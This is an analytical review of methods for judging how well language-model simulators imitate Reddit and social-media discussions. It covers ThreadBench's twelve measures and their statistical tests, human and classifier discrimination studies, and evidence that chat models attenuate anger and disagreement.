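Comment length affects these measures. To avoid zeros, the ThreadBench version of self-BLEU-4 adds one to its counts. A five-word comment contains two four-word sequences, so even if neither appears in the other comment, the four-word part of its score is (0 + 1)/(2 + 1), or one third. For a 50-word comment, it is 1/48. A simulator that writes very short comments can therefore look repetitive without repeating any phrases. To check whether length affected similarity of meaning, Yu and colleagues kept only comments of at least 15 words. The gap between real and simulated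 threads remained.

StorySeeker, a classifier, measures storytelling by estimating the probability that a comment tells a story. It cannot check whether the story is true, so an invented anecdote counts as much as a real one. A thread's score is the average probability across its comments, so many comments that each slightly resemble a story can raise it as much as one complete story.

Reply-tree measures are based on who answered whom, not on what the comments say. The average depth is 1 if everyone answers the original post, and it rises as people answer each other. Structural virality is the average number of reply links between two connected comments. In a chain of four comments, each answering the one before, the average depth is 2.5 and the structural virality is 1.67. If the other three all answer the first comment instead, the figures are 1.75 and 1.5. Neither measure can distinguish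 a long quarrel from a long exchange of compliments, so they can indicate tone only when combined with measures of the text.

### ThreadBench's twelve measures

ThreadBench combines most of these instruments. It contains 9,817 Reddit threads about cameras, celebrities, cellphones, games, health, movies, news and TV series, which Yu and colleagues divide further into 116 subdomains, mostly individual subreddits. Each thread gets one score on each of twelve measures, in four families:

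| Family | Measure | Score for one thread |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | Self-BLEU-4 | Average overlap in wording between two comments |
| Uniformity | Self-BERTScore | Average similarity between two comments' words in context |
| Uniformity | Semantic similarity | Average similarity in meaning between two comments |
| Expression | Story probability | Average StorySeeker probability |
| Expression | Emotion entropy | Variety of the comments' most probable emotions |
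| Tone | Polite rate | Share of comments that Polite Guard labels polite |
| Tone | Neutral rate | Share that it labels neutral |
| Tone | Impolite rate | Share that it labels impolite |
| Tone | Disagreement rate | Share of replies that a classifier labels as disagreeing with what they answer |
| Interaction | Average depth | Average level of a comment in the reply tree |
| Interaction | Structural virality | Average number of reply links between two connected comments |
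| Interaction | Length variation | Standard deviation of comment length, divided by the average length |

Emotion entropy uses a classifier trained on the GoEmotions labels. If p is the share of comments with a given emotion, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the emotions present in the thread. If ten comments divide 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 among five emotions, H is 2.17 bits. If they divide 6 and 4 between two emotions, it is 0.97, and if all ten share one emotion, it is zero. The measure takes no account of which emotions they are. Six angry and four disgusted comments have the same entropy as six joyful and four grateful ones, so a simulator could replace a forum's anger with joy and still pass.

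ThreadBench has no measure of toxicity or anger. Its closest measure of hostility is the impolite rate, which relies on a classifier trained on customer service. None of the forums is devoted to political argument. ThreadBench is therefore better at showing whether a simulated discussion has a realistic variety of comments than whether it is as hostile as the real one.

### Two tests and four invented scores

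For each measure, Yu and colleagues compare the scores of 150 real threads with those of 150 generated ones. The Mann-Whitney test pairs every real thread with every generated one and counts how often the real one scores higher. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the real thread scores higher about half the time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares, at each possible score, the share of real threads at or below it with the share of generated ones. The largest gap between the two shares is the test's distance.

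Both tests give a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two distributions were the same. A measure passes if both p-values are 0.05 or more.

The tests show only whether a difference is detectable, so Yu and colleagues also report its size in two ways. Cliff's delta takes every pair of scores, one from each sample, and is the share of pairs in which the first sample's score is higher minus the share in which it is lower. It is 0 when neither sample tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 when the samples do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the scores in one sample would have to move to reproduce the other.

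A small example with invented toxicity scores shows why one number is not enough. Each sample has four comments:

| Sample | Toxicity scores | Mean | Cliff's delta, real over model | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.02, 0.05, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.2675 | – | – |
| Model A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.0425 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.26, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.2675 | 0 | 0.5 |

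Pairing each of the four real scores with each of a model's four scores gives 16 pairs. Against Model A, the real comment scores higher in 12 pairs, lower in 3 and the same in one, so Cliff's delta is (12 − 3)/16, or 0.56. Against Model B, it scores higher in 8 and lower in 8, so the delta is 0. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, half of the real comments score 0.10 or lower, compared with all of Model A's and none of Model B's, so the gap at that score is 0.5 for both models.

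Model A produces less toxic comments than the community, as both the mean and Cliff's delta show. Model B matches the community's mean exactly and has a delta of zero, but it produces neither the calm comments nor the hostile ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance shows that a model's scores differ from the community's, but not how. The Wasserstein distances are almost the same, at 0.225 and 0.23, even though the two models fail in opposite ways. A researcher needs the mean or Cliff's delta to see the direction of a difference, and a plot of the scores to see its shape.

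### What a pass is worth

With only four comments in each sample, both models would pass both tests, because gaps this large often arise by chance in samples this small. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value is about 0.77. If every score appeared 40 times, the averages and distances would not change, but Model A would fail both tests. Model B would fail the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test but still pass the Mann-Whitney test, which is a good reason to require models to pass both.

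The meaning of a pass therefore depends on the number of threads. With n threads in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects a gap larger than roughly 1.36 × √(2/n). With 15 threads, the shares can differ by about 50 percentage points and still pass. The limit falls to about 16 points with 150 threads and 5 points with 1,500. Testing fewer threads can therefore raise a weak simulator's pass rate, and a good simulator may fail on trivial differences when thousands of threads are tested. Pass rates are comparable only between studies with the same sample size.

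To argue that two distributions are nearly the same, researchers need equivalence testing. They choose in advance the largest difference they will tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. By convention, a Cliff's delta below 0.147 is negligible. With 150 threads in each sample, researchers could rule out a true delta of 0.147 only if the observed delta were below about 0.04. Yu and colleagues found average deltas of 0.036 to 0.059 between two samples of real threads, so even real discussions would often fail this test. A convincing claim of equivalence would need considerably more than 150 threads per sample.

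Yu and colleagues used their 200 real-versus-real comparisons in each domain to check how often real discussions pass their rule. Two samples of real threads passed the Mann-Whitney test in 95.0 percent of comparisons, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test in 97.0 percent, and both in 94.3 percent, so the rule rarely rejects real threads on any single measure.

If the twelve measures were independent, two real samples would pass all of them about 49 percent of the time (0.943¹²) and would pass 11.3 on average. A simulator that passes eleven may therefore be as close to real Reddit as another real sample is. Some measures overlap, however. For instance, a thread with more impolite comments has less room for polite ones. Failures therefore tend to occur together, and the chance of a perfect score is probably higher than 49 percent.

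Researchers who run many tests often require stronger evidence of a difference in each one, for example by lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/12. This makes sense when they are trying to find a difference. In ThreadBench, the desired result is a pass, which means that no difference was found, so the same correction would make passing easier.

Each measure also has its own test, so a simulator could pass all twelve tests and still put rudeness in the wrong threads. It could produce the right numbers of impolite threads and deep threads, but put the rudeness in short exchanges when on Reddit it occurs in long arguments.

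### How OASIS and SynthPAI did

These cautions apply mainly to simulators that pass, and the two existing simulators in the study mostly fail. Yu and colleagues tested OASIS and SynthPAI, which writes Reddit discussions from invented user profiles, with three language models in all eight domains. In each combination of domain and model, the systems passed at most two of the twelve measures, with pass rates from 0 to 17 percent. Of 288 results each, OASIS passed 15 and SynthPAI passed 18. Two samples of real threads compared with each other would have passed about 272.

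The two systems fail in different ways. With GPT-5.4 mini, their comments differ from real ones in features that anyone can count:

| Feature | Real | OASIS | SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 19 | 56 | 7 |
| Length variation within a thread | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Comments that answer another comment | 46% | 0% | 85% |
| Comments that open by agreeing | 6% | 35% | 30% |
| Comments that hedge | 5% | 10% | 4% |

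OASIS comments are long and vary little in length, while SynthPAI comments are short and form long reply chains. Both sets express agreement more often than real comments do. Depending on the domain, 23 to 44 percent of OASIS comments and 20 to 34 percent of SynthPAI comments open with a word such as "yeah," "exactly" or "same," compared with 6 to 9 percent of real ones. This count needs no trained classifier, so it avoids most of the errors described above, although a sarcastic "yeah, right" would still count as agreement.

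Some of the failures come from a system's design. OASIS never lets one commenter answer another, so its distance from real threads on both reply-tree measures is identical for all three language models, and a better model would not change it. Similarity in meaning does depend on the model. OASIS comments were 2.0 to 2.9 times as similar to each other as real ones with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 2.6 to 3.8 times with the older GPT-4o mini.

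OASIS agrees a lot, yet nine of its 15 passes were on the disagreement rate, probably because open disagreement is rare in many real threads too. In the health domain, two samples of real threads passed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on this measure all 200 times, with a median p-value of 0.99, as would happen if most threads scored zero or close to it. A simulator whose users hardly ever object can easily pass such a test. The twelve measures do not include the rate at which comments open by agreeing, which is where OASIS differs most from real users in tone.

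## Asking readers and classifiers to tell real from generated

ThreadBench scores one trait at a time, so it misses any difference that nobody thought to measure. In a discrimination test, a judge instead labels texts as real or generated, and the score is how often the judge is right. The judge may be a person, who usually sees a handful of texts and gets no feedback, or a classifier, which learns from labelled examples and then sorts new texts. With equal numbers of real and generated texts, guessing would be right half the time.

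Tests with readers show whether people would mistake generated comments for real ones, which matters most to moderators and anyone worried about covert posting. Tests with classifiers measure detectability, or how well a program can learn to separate generated comments from real ones. Classifier tests are more useful to social scientists, because a difference too slight for a reader to notice can still distort a simulation.

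### Reddit threads side by side

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested readers on whole conversations. They took Reddit posts on subjects such as food, sport and relationships, and had Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o rewrite the comments under them. Each generated comment had the same place in the reply tree as the original and about the same length. Both versions showed the same usernames and profile pictures, so only the wording differed. The researchers prompted the models to give opinions, make some typos and often leave off the final full stop, and not to reassure people or explicitly agree with them.

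Participants saw the two versions side by side and chose the one they thought was human. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,205 judgments from 203 participants. Participants chose correctly 61 percent of the time overall, 56 percent for threads by Llama 3 70B and 66 percent for threads by GPT-4o.

Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. Suppose that a reader knows the answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, getting half of those right. Then

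k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.61

and k is 0.22, so the readers knew in about 22 percent of cases. The same calculation gives 12 percent for Llama 3 70B and 32 percent for GPT-4o. Real readers also have hunches, which lie somewhere between knowing and guessing, so k is a way of rescaling the score rather than a count of moments when someone spotted a fake.

The threads ranged from one comment to sixteen. Bouleimen and colleagues expected longer threads to be easier to judge, since readers have more chances to notice something odd, but accuracy did not rise steadily with length. Participants did significantly better with eight comments than with one, but with sixteen their accuracy fell back towards chance, perhaps because they stopped reading carefully.

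### What the readers noticed

Afterwards, participants described how they had told the threads apart. The researchers sorted the answers of the 58 people who had got at least 80 percent of their pairs right:

| Complaint about the generated comments | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Too formal, polished or robotic | 49% |
| Too few typos, too little slang | 21% |
| Too much agreement, too little personality | 19% |
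| Too much explanation | 16% |
| Too polite | 14% |
| No sarcasm, irony or humour | 12% |
| No profanity or other emotional language | 12% |

The second-to-last complaint is about what the researchers call "tone." They report a figure of 49 percent for it in the text, but their results table lists that figure under formality.

Most of these complaints describe attenuation. The models wrote comments that were less rough, less funny and less rude than those on Reddit. They also seemed to agree too much, even though the prompt told them not to. OASIS also produced agreeable threads.

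There are two reasons not to rely heavily on this list. Fourteen percent of the answers mentioned length, and several people complained that the generated comments were longer, although the models had been given the word counts of the real ones. The models may have exceeded those counts, or, as Bouleimen and colleagues suggest, the generated comments may have conveyed less in the same number of words. Readers may also have invented a reason after choosing.

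The other problem is that participants could reach 80 percent by luck. Most judged six pairs, so they needed five or six right. If all 203 participants had had the same 61 percent chance of judging each pair correctly, about 51 would still have scored that well. The 58 "best judges" may therefore have been little better than the rest, and their explanations may have been no more reliable.

### What counts as passing

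Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that the models passed because participants were wrong 39 percent of the time, above the traditional Turing test threshold of 30 percent. The threshold comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, who imagined a questioner exchanging messages with a person and a machine and trying to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years the average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes.

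Turing's figure was a forecast about computers, not a pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the forecast from the test and treats the percentage as something a tester can adjust. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some accounts score the test by Turing's figure, while others require the machine to convince the questioner that it is the human more often than chance.

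A 30 percent threshold is a lenient standard for imitating a community, because a reader who is right 70 percent of the time knows the answer in 40 percent of cases and guesses in the rest. Turing's questioner can also probe both parties, whereas participants in the Reddit study could only read. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports that people who held the conversations were right 64.8 percent of the time, and people who only read the transcripts were right 48.6 percent of the time. The two groups came from different populations, so reading may not explain the whole gap, but the result gives little reason to apply a threshold meant for questioners to readers.

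If a match means that people cannot tell real text from generated text, they should be right about 50 percent of the time. Assuming the 1,205 judgments are independent, chance would rarely move the score more than three points from 50, so 61 percent is clearly not a match. Llama 3 70B came much closer to matching than GPT-4o did.

A model can also miss the 50 percent expected of a perfect imitation by scoring too high. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran five-minute conversations in which participants picked GPT-4.5, playing a humanlike persona, as the human 73 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for GPT-4o without a persona. At 73 percent, GPT-4.5 fitted participants' idea of a human better than the real humans did. On a forum, a model could do this by exaggerating what readers expect. If they think of Reddit as rude, exaggerated rudeness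 might be judged human more often than the real amount.

### Human imitators did worse than GPT-3

*Social Simulacra* (2022), the forerunner of the Reddit study, had people as well as a model write imitations. It introduced a tool that uses GPT-3 to fill a planned forum with discussions, so that designers can see what might go wrong before launch. To test it, the researchers chose 50 subreddits created after the model's release. Participants browsed each real subreddit, then tried to pick the real thread from a pair in which the other was generated. They were wrong 41 percent of the time. *Social Simulacra* used real Reddit conversations before Bouleimen and colleagues did, although they call their experiment the first of its kind to do so.

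A separate group of participants tried to tell the real threads from threads written by paid crowdworkers, and were wrong only 32 percent of the time. The crowdworkers had read the subreddit's goal and rules and written posts and comments as if they were members. They were not ideal imitators, since they spent only about ten minutes each and had no stake in the subject. Still, the result shows that readers can reject a thread because its writers don't sound like members, even when those writers are human.

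Information about the community made a large difference for GPT-3 too. When the researchers left the subreddit's goal and rules out of the prompt, the error rate fell from 41 to 21 percent, and some threads were generic or off topic.

The table puts these scores on the same scale:

| Imitator | Source | Readers correct | Cases known, if readers otherwise guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Bouleimen and colleagues | 56% | 12% |
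| GPT-3 | *Social Simulacra* | 59% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | Bouleimen and colleagues | 66% | 32% |
| Crowdworkers | *Social Simulacra* | 68% | 36% |
| Turing's forecast | Turing (1950) | 70% | 40% |

GPT-3, from 2020, did about as well as the two models from 2024. The designs differ too much for a strict ranking, but GPT-3 may have done this well because the version used was a base model. Its prompt resembled the code of a forum page and left a comment for it to complete, whereas the newer models were chat models told to behave like Reddit users.

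### The result depends on the reader

With more recent models, readers can do no better than chance at picking out the real reply, even on a familiar platform. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to reply as particular people. They showed 360 participants a user's earlier comments and two possible replies, one of them real. For Reddit, participants chose the model's reply over the real one 41 to 52 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

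The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally did better than the participants at judging the same kind of pairs, so the pairs contained usable evidence that the participants missed.

Some readers miss much less generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong about only one of 300 articles, each either human-written or generated. However, an article contains far more evidence than a forum comment. The expert raters in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) flagged replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 as generated much more often than Reddit comments, but they also wrongly flagged about one in five of the human comments.

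By late 2026, language models could themselves detect generated text well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully generated documents, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. The model also gave reasons for its classifications, which most detectors cannot do. The documents averaged 751 words, so these figures do not carry over to one-line replies. For whole threads, such a model could replace a panel of readers and list the signs that each thread was generated, though its explanations would need checking, just as the participants' did.

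### Nine models against a trained classifier

Pagan and colleagues argue that human judgment is too easy a test, so they replaced readers with BERT, a small language model that researchers often train to sort text. They had nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, write replies based on persona descriptions. GPT-4o had written these descriptions from users' earlier replies on X, Bluesky or r/politics. The researchers mixed the generated replies with an equal number of human ones, trained BERT to tell them apart on part of the mix, and tested it on the rest. They did this three times and averaged the results.

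With these persona prompts, BERT distinguished real replies from generated ones with at least 85 percent accuracy for every model on every platform. That is equivalent to identifying at least 70 percent of the replies reliably and guessing at random on the rest. Adding examples of each user's writing and related earlier posts lowered the accuracy, but never to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

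BERT was least accurate on replies from the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus. Pagan and colleagues suggest that assistant training adds stylistic regularities that make text more machine-like, which agrees with what readers said about formality and politeness. The evidence is limited, though, because most of the nine models appear in only one version, so the base and chat models differ in more than their training. The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

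Increasing a model's size did not help it pass as human. Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as Llama 3.1 8B, but its replies were about as easy to detect as those of smaller models, or easier. One large model from 2024 is limited evidence, but Wang and colleagues found something similar with newer ones. When Sonnet 4.6 judged how human the replies looked, GPT-5 and the very large Qwen3.5-397B scored little better than Qwen3-8B had before any special training. Their replies were wordy and hedged, and read like an assistant's. A model can evidently become much more capable without sounding more like a forum user.

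BERT's classifications do not show which features it used, so Pagan and colleagues used two other methods to find what distinguishes generated text from real text. One was their ranking of countable features, which placed toxicity near the top. Among the other features, hashtags and emoji were important on X, while word count and average word length were important on Bluesky and Reddit.

On Reddit, the classifier's top features included a measure of how varied a reply's words are. This measure equals log₂ n for a reply of n words with no repetition, so in short replies it depends almost entirely on length. Part of the classifier's success on Reddit may therefore come from the request for one-sentence replies rather than from the models' style.

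The other analysis used Empath, the word-list program with about 200 themes. Generated and human replies differed in positive emotion, affection and optimism on more than one platform. On r/politics they also differed in aggression and power, and every model differed significantly from people on at least 12 of the 20 themes that most often distinguished the two. These tests show that the rates differ but don't measure the size of the differences.

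### Word counts are often enough

Münker and colleagues gave their classifier a harder task, sorting replies into three groups instead of two: human replies on X, replies by a prompted Qwen3 8B, and replies by a version of the model they had fine-tuned on other users' replies. All the replies came from political discussions in English or German. With three equally common groups, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.33.

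| Replies | F1, English | F1, German |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Prompted model | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.73 |

These figures come from the best combination of features, which included word counts and measures of meaning, grammar and emotion. The classifier recognized prompted replies most easily. It did less well on human and fine-tuned replies, but still far better than guessing.

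Most of that complexity was unnecessary for the prompted replies. A method that only counts words, giving more weight to those that occur in few texts, reached 0.78 in English and 0.83 in German. It ignores word order, so it can't detect arguments or jokes. The prompted model also used words such as "and" and "because" in a distinctive way, which Münker and colleagues interpret as a sign that its sentences are more complicated than those people write on X.

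A classifier can thus tell real text from generated text without picking up anything a reader would call tone. This is useful for detection, but it makes a high score hard to interpret.

### Why readers and classifiers disagree

Part of the gap between 61 and 85 percent comes from the tasks. Bouleimen and colleagues tested threads by two fairly large chat models, while Pagan and colleagues tested single replies by mostly small ones. But readers and classifiers also disagree about the same texts, as Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, showed with GPT-2. They varied how freely the model could choose each word and gave passages of 192 tokens to both kinds of judge:

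| Words GPT-2 could choose from | Classifier correct | Readers correct |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 most likely | 88% | 64% |
| The most likely, up to 96% of the total probability | 81% | 77% |
| All | 79% | 71% |

When GPT-2 could use any word, it sometimes picked an unlikely one and wrote something odd or contradictory, which readers noticed. Limiting it to the 40 most likely words at each step prevented many of these mistakes, so readers got worse at spotting generated text. But the limit also made it use common words too often, which helped the classifier. A person reading one passage can't tell that a word appears slightly too often across thousands of them.

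Classifiers also see far more labelled examples than human readers do. Each training set for Ippolito and colleagues' classifier had 500,000 passages. The online workers they first hired were right about half the time, even on the longest passages. University students who had gone through ten examples as a group were right more than 70 percent of the time, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Participants in a forum study might well improve if researchers showed them some labelled threads first.

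Readers are especially poor at noticing a lack of variety. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) explains that human ratings capture the quality of individual texts but miss the diversity of the whole set. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes the same point about simulated people, including when the judges are language models. A simulator that always gives the reply judges like best will outscore a real person, whose replies vary. If a model wrote the same believable complaint in a thousand threads, each reader would see it once and accept it, but a classifier would quickly learn to recognize it.

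The 2019 paper proposes a score called HUSE that uses both kinds of evidence. Each text gets two numbers, a human rating and the probability the model assigns to it. A simple classifier then uses those numbers to label texts as real or generated, and HUSE is twice its error rate. The score is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it makes no mistakes. A model that repeats a few excellent comments would get good ratings, but its score would be lower because it would assign very low probabilities to many real comments.

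### Detectability does not measure affect

Neither kind of test shows whether a model has matched a community's emotions. Suppose that one feature, such as an angry remark or a hashtag, appears in a share a of one set of comments and a smaller share b of the other, and that a judge has nothing else to go on. Whether the judge compares two comments or sorts them one by one, the best possible accuracy is

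½ + (a − b)/2

A model can make angry comments half as often as the forum it imitates and still seem to imitate it almost perfectly. If 12 percent of the forum's comments are angry and only 6 percent of the model's are, a judge who recognizes anger perfectly but has no other clue will be right only 53 percent of the time about whether a comment is real or generated.

Now suppose a second model matches the anger exactly but puts a hashtag in 80 percent of its replies, on a platform where people use one in only 10 percent of theirs. A classifier can be right 85 percent of the time from hashtags alone. Judged by detectability, this model fails and the first is almost indistinguishable from people, even though this model is the one that reproduces the community's anger.

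A difference in rates is easier to detect with more text per judgment. In the first example, a judge who counted angry comments would be right about 65 percent of the time with eight independent comments from each side, and about 93 percent of the time with a hundred. Participants in forum studies do not read that many, and the lack of a steady length effect in the Reddit study suggests that they do not keep count. Measuring the two rates directly is a better way to find out whether a model generates enough angry comments.

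Pagan and colleagues' results include an example of this mismatch. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest models for BERT to detect, but also among those with the most Empath themes that differed significantly from human replies. A researcher who chose either model because it was hard to detect could have ended up with a worse match in emotion and subject matter.

Researchers could learn more from a classifier by removing hashtags, emoji and links, comparing replies of similar length, and training it again. If its accuracy falls from 85 to 60 percent, most of its original advantage over chance came from formatting and length. They could also train a classifier only on scores for anger, warmth, toxicity and similar traits. If it can still tell real replies from generated ones, the two differ in affect, at least as those instruments measure it. Otherwise, the remaining differences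 are probably in something other than affect, though the classifier could miss a small difference in a rare emotion.

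## How the emotions of chat models differ from those of real commenters

The best evidence about emotion comes from studies that score it directly, because a classifier can detect generated replies without measuring how angry they are. Most of these studies find less anger in text by chat models than in text by people. Their results for sadness, fear and sarcasm vary much more, partly because the researchers gave the models very different tasks.

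### Answering as an assistant

In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave posts about climate change to four chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The posts were 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments, sampled evenly across months so that no single event dominated. In the continuation task, a short prompt told the model to assume it was the author and expand the text. In the response task, the model received only the post, as if a chatbot user had typed it. A classifier then labelled each text as anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, surprise or neutral.

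When Gemma continued angry Reddit comments, 34 percent of the continuations were also angry. The emotion carried over in 38 percent of continuations of fearful comments, 22 percent for disgust, 13 percent for sadness and 10 percent for joy. When Gemma replied to comments instead, more than half of its replies to each kind of emotional comment were neutral. The other models also tended towards neutral.

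These figures compare each generated text with the post the model read, not with a person's reply to that post. People often answer angry posts calmly, so the right baseline would be the share of real replies to angry comments that are also angry. Without it, the results show that the models' texts are less angry than the posts, but not that they are less angry than people's replies.

Even if most angry posts lose their anger, the total amount of anger can rise. Suppose that 10 percent of posts are angry and 34 percent of those stay angry, while 15 percent of all the other posts turn angry. The new share of angry texts is

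0.10 × 0.34 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.169

or about 17 percent. Something similar may have happened in the study. Gemma answered 21 percent of disgusted comments and 14 percent of surprised ones with anger. Xu and colleagues conclude that models soften negative emotions, but they also write that the overall proportion of anger increased in all cases.

Their table of emotional intensity does not resolve this. For each emotion on each platform, it lists eight comparisons between generated texts and the original posts. The seven Twitter rows are identical to the seven Reddit rows except for their labels. For example, the Reddit row for anger, which shows a significant fall in all eight comparisons, is the same as the Twitter row for disgust. Two separate datasets are very unlikely to produce the same seven patterns, so at least half of the table is probably wrong. The general drift towards neutral is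 a safer finding than any claim about a particular emotion.

For *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected 24,114 posts and 138,758 human replies from 55 mental-health subreddits. They gave the posts to GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, then compared each model's reply with the average of the human replies to the same post. They counted words with LIWC, a widely used word-list program, and used trained classifiers to measure formality, empathy and politeness. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo. The other two models showed similar trends.

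| Measure | GPT-4 Turbo compared with Reddit members |
|---|---|
| Anger words | 90% lower |
| Swear words | 99% lower |
| Sadness words | 74% higher |
| "I," "me" and similar words | 70% lower |
| Formality | 30% higher |
| Empathy | 19% higher |
| Politeness | 18% higher |
| Variety among replies | 57% lower |

The rise in sadness words does not mean that the model sounded sad, because a word list counts "it's understandable that you feel sad" as sadness even though it describes the reader's feelings. The empathy score is also hard to interpret. A clinical psychologist on the team rated 100 of the generated replies and gave them an average of 1.82 out of 5 for emotional attunement, because they relied on stock phrases and often missed the details of a post. But the psychologist did not rate any human replies, which might not have scored higher.

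Saha and colleagues gave the models no instructions, so the models answered as assistants, and some replies began by explaining that an AI has no personal experiences. The study is good evidence about what people get if they bring their problems to a chatbot instead of Reddit. It is weaker evidence about whether a model could pass for a member of these communities, because the researchers didn't ask the models to imitate one.

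### Playing a member

Model output can be even further from real posts when researchers do ask the model to write as a community member. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2025), in *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities*, had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B write 360 social media posts each. Every prompt told the model to imagine being a person with a disability, or with a specific condition such as blindness, autism or depression, and to write a post introducing themselves and, for example, sharing the emotions they had felt that day. The researchers compared these posts with about 1,250 from six disability subreddits, all by people who mentioned their own disability.

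VADER classified between 96 and almost 100 percent of each model's posts as positive, but 53 percent of the real posts as negative. Another classifier detected signs of moderate or severe depression in 47 percent of the real posts. It detected them in none of GPT-4o mini's posts, one of Mixtral's and 15 of Gemini's. All 16 cases were moderate and came from the 60 posts that each model was prompted to write as a person with depression. Even for Gemini, that is only a quarter of those posts.

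Genre explains part of this gap. People who introduce themselves to strangers tend to be upbeat, while many people write to a support forum because something has gone wrong. A comparison with real people's introductions would have been fairer. Genre is a weaker explanation for the depression prompts, since one of them asked directly for the day's emotions.

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) reports that models playing patients express more distress than human actors in the same role. The actors' responses were neutral 69.3 percent of the time and fearful 2.6 percent of the time. The models were neutral about 18 percentage points less often and fearful about 7 points more often, and they also expressed more disgust and sadness. Mixtral 8x7B, which wrote almost only cheerful posts when playing a disabled user, differed most from the actors. Actors may show less fear than real patients,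 so the study doesn't compare models with ordinary people. But it does show that chat models can express negative emotion in at least some roles.

Political argument tests whether chat models can produce opposition. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo replace more than 5,000 comments from 2016 in each of r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton, subreddits that supported the two main candidates in that year's US presidential election. Each was the last comment in a branch of a thread, and the model wrote its replacement using the same person's comments from 2015 as a guide.

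In r/The_Donald, 22.3 percent of the user histories opposed the candidate, as did 11.0 percent in r/HillaryClinton, but opposition almost disappeared from the generated comments. The histories are an imperfect standard because the real comments that the model had to replace were largely neutral about the candidates. Cirulli and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by replacing the real history with a single invented comment, strongly for or strongly against the candidate. More than half of the model's output supported the candidate after the favourable comment, but less than 30 percent opposed the candidate after the hostile one, so the model was easier to push towards support than towards opposition.

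The model's temperature setting could have contributed. The researchers set it to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely word at every step. A model that gave dissent a slightly lower probability than agreement in every thread would then never dissent. However, Cirulli and colleagues report similar results from a few tests at other temperatures.

They also found violent language in no more than about 1 percent of generated comments. This shows attenuation only if real users' comments contained it more often. GPT-4 labelled both the real comments and the ones it generated, so it may have missed some hostility in both.

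### An apparent exception on r/science

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, reach the opposite conclusion about anger. They write that their model overstates anger and understates joy, but their statistics imply the reverse.

They gave Gemini 1.0 Pro a thread from r/science with one comment missing, along with earlier comments by the missing comment's author, and asked it to fill the gap in that person's style. A classifier scored the real and generated comments for each emotion. For every trait, the researchers then calculated

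difference = real score − generated score

and used a t-test to check whether the average difference was zero. The sign of the t-statistic is the sign of the average difference. If it is positive, real comments score higher and the model shows too little of the trait. Jain and colleagues give this interpretation themselves when they set out the test.

The model overstates joy and understates anger. The real comments contain less joy than the generated ones (the reported t-statistic is −29.79) and more anger (+42.96).

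The researchers apply the definition correctly to other traits in the same table:

| Trait | Real minus generated | What the definition implies | What Jain and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Negative | The model is more formal | The model is more formal |
| Statements | Negative | The model makes more statements | The model makes more statements |
| Joy | Negative | The model shows more joy | The model shows less joy |
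| Anger | Positive | The model shows less anger | The model shows more anger |

The paper's p-values may have caused the confusion. The paper supports its claim about joy with a p-value of 1.00 from a test of the null hypothesis that the average difference is zero or below. A p-value that high gives no reason to doubt that hypothesis, which again implies more joy in the generated comments.

Jain and colleagues may have subtracted in the other direction when they ran the analysis. Then their conclusions about joy and anger would be right, but those about formality and statements would be wrong, and Gemini would be less formal than the average Reddit user. That would contradict Saha and colleagues and the readers who complained about polished, robotic comments in the side-by-side test of Reddit threads. The simplest explanation is that the formula is correct as written and Jain and colleagues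 misread the results for joy and anger, but only their code could confirm this.

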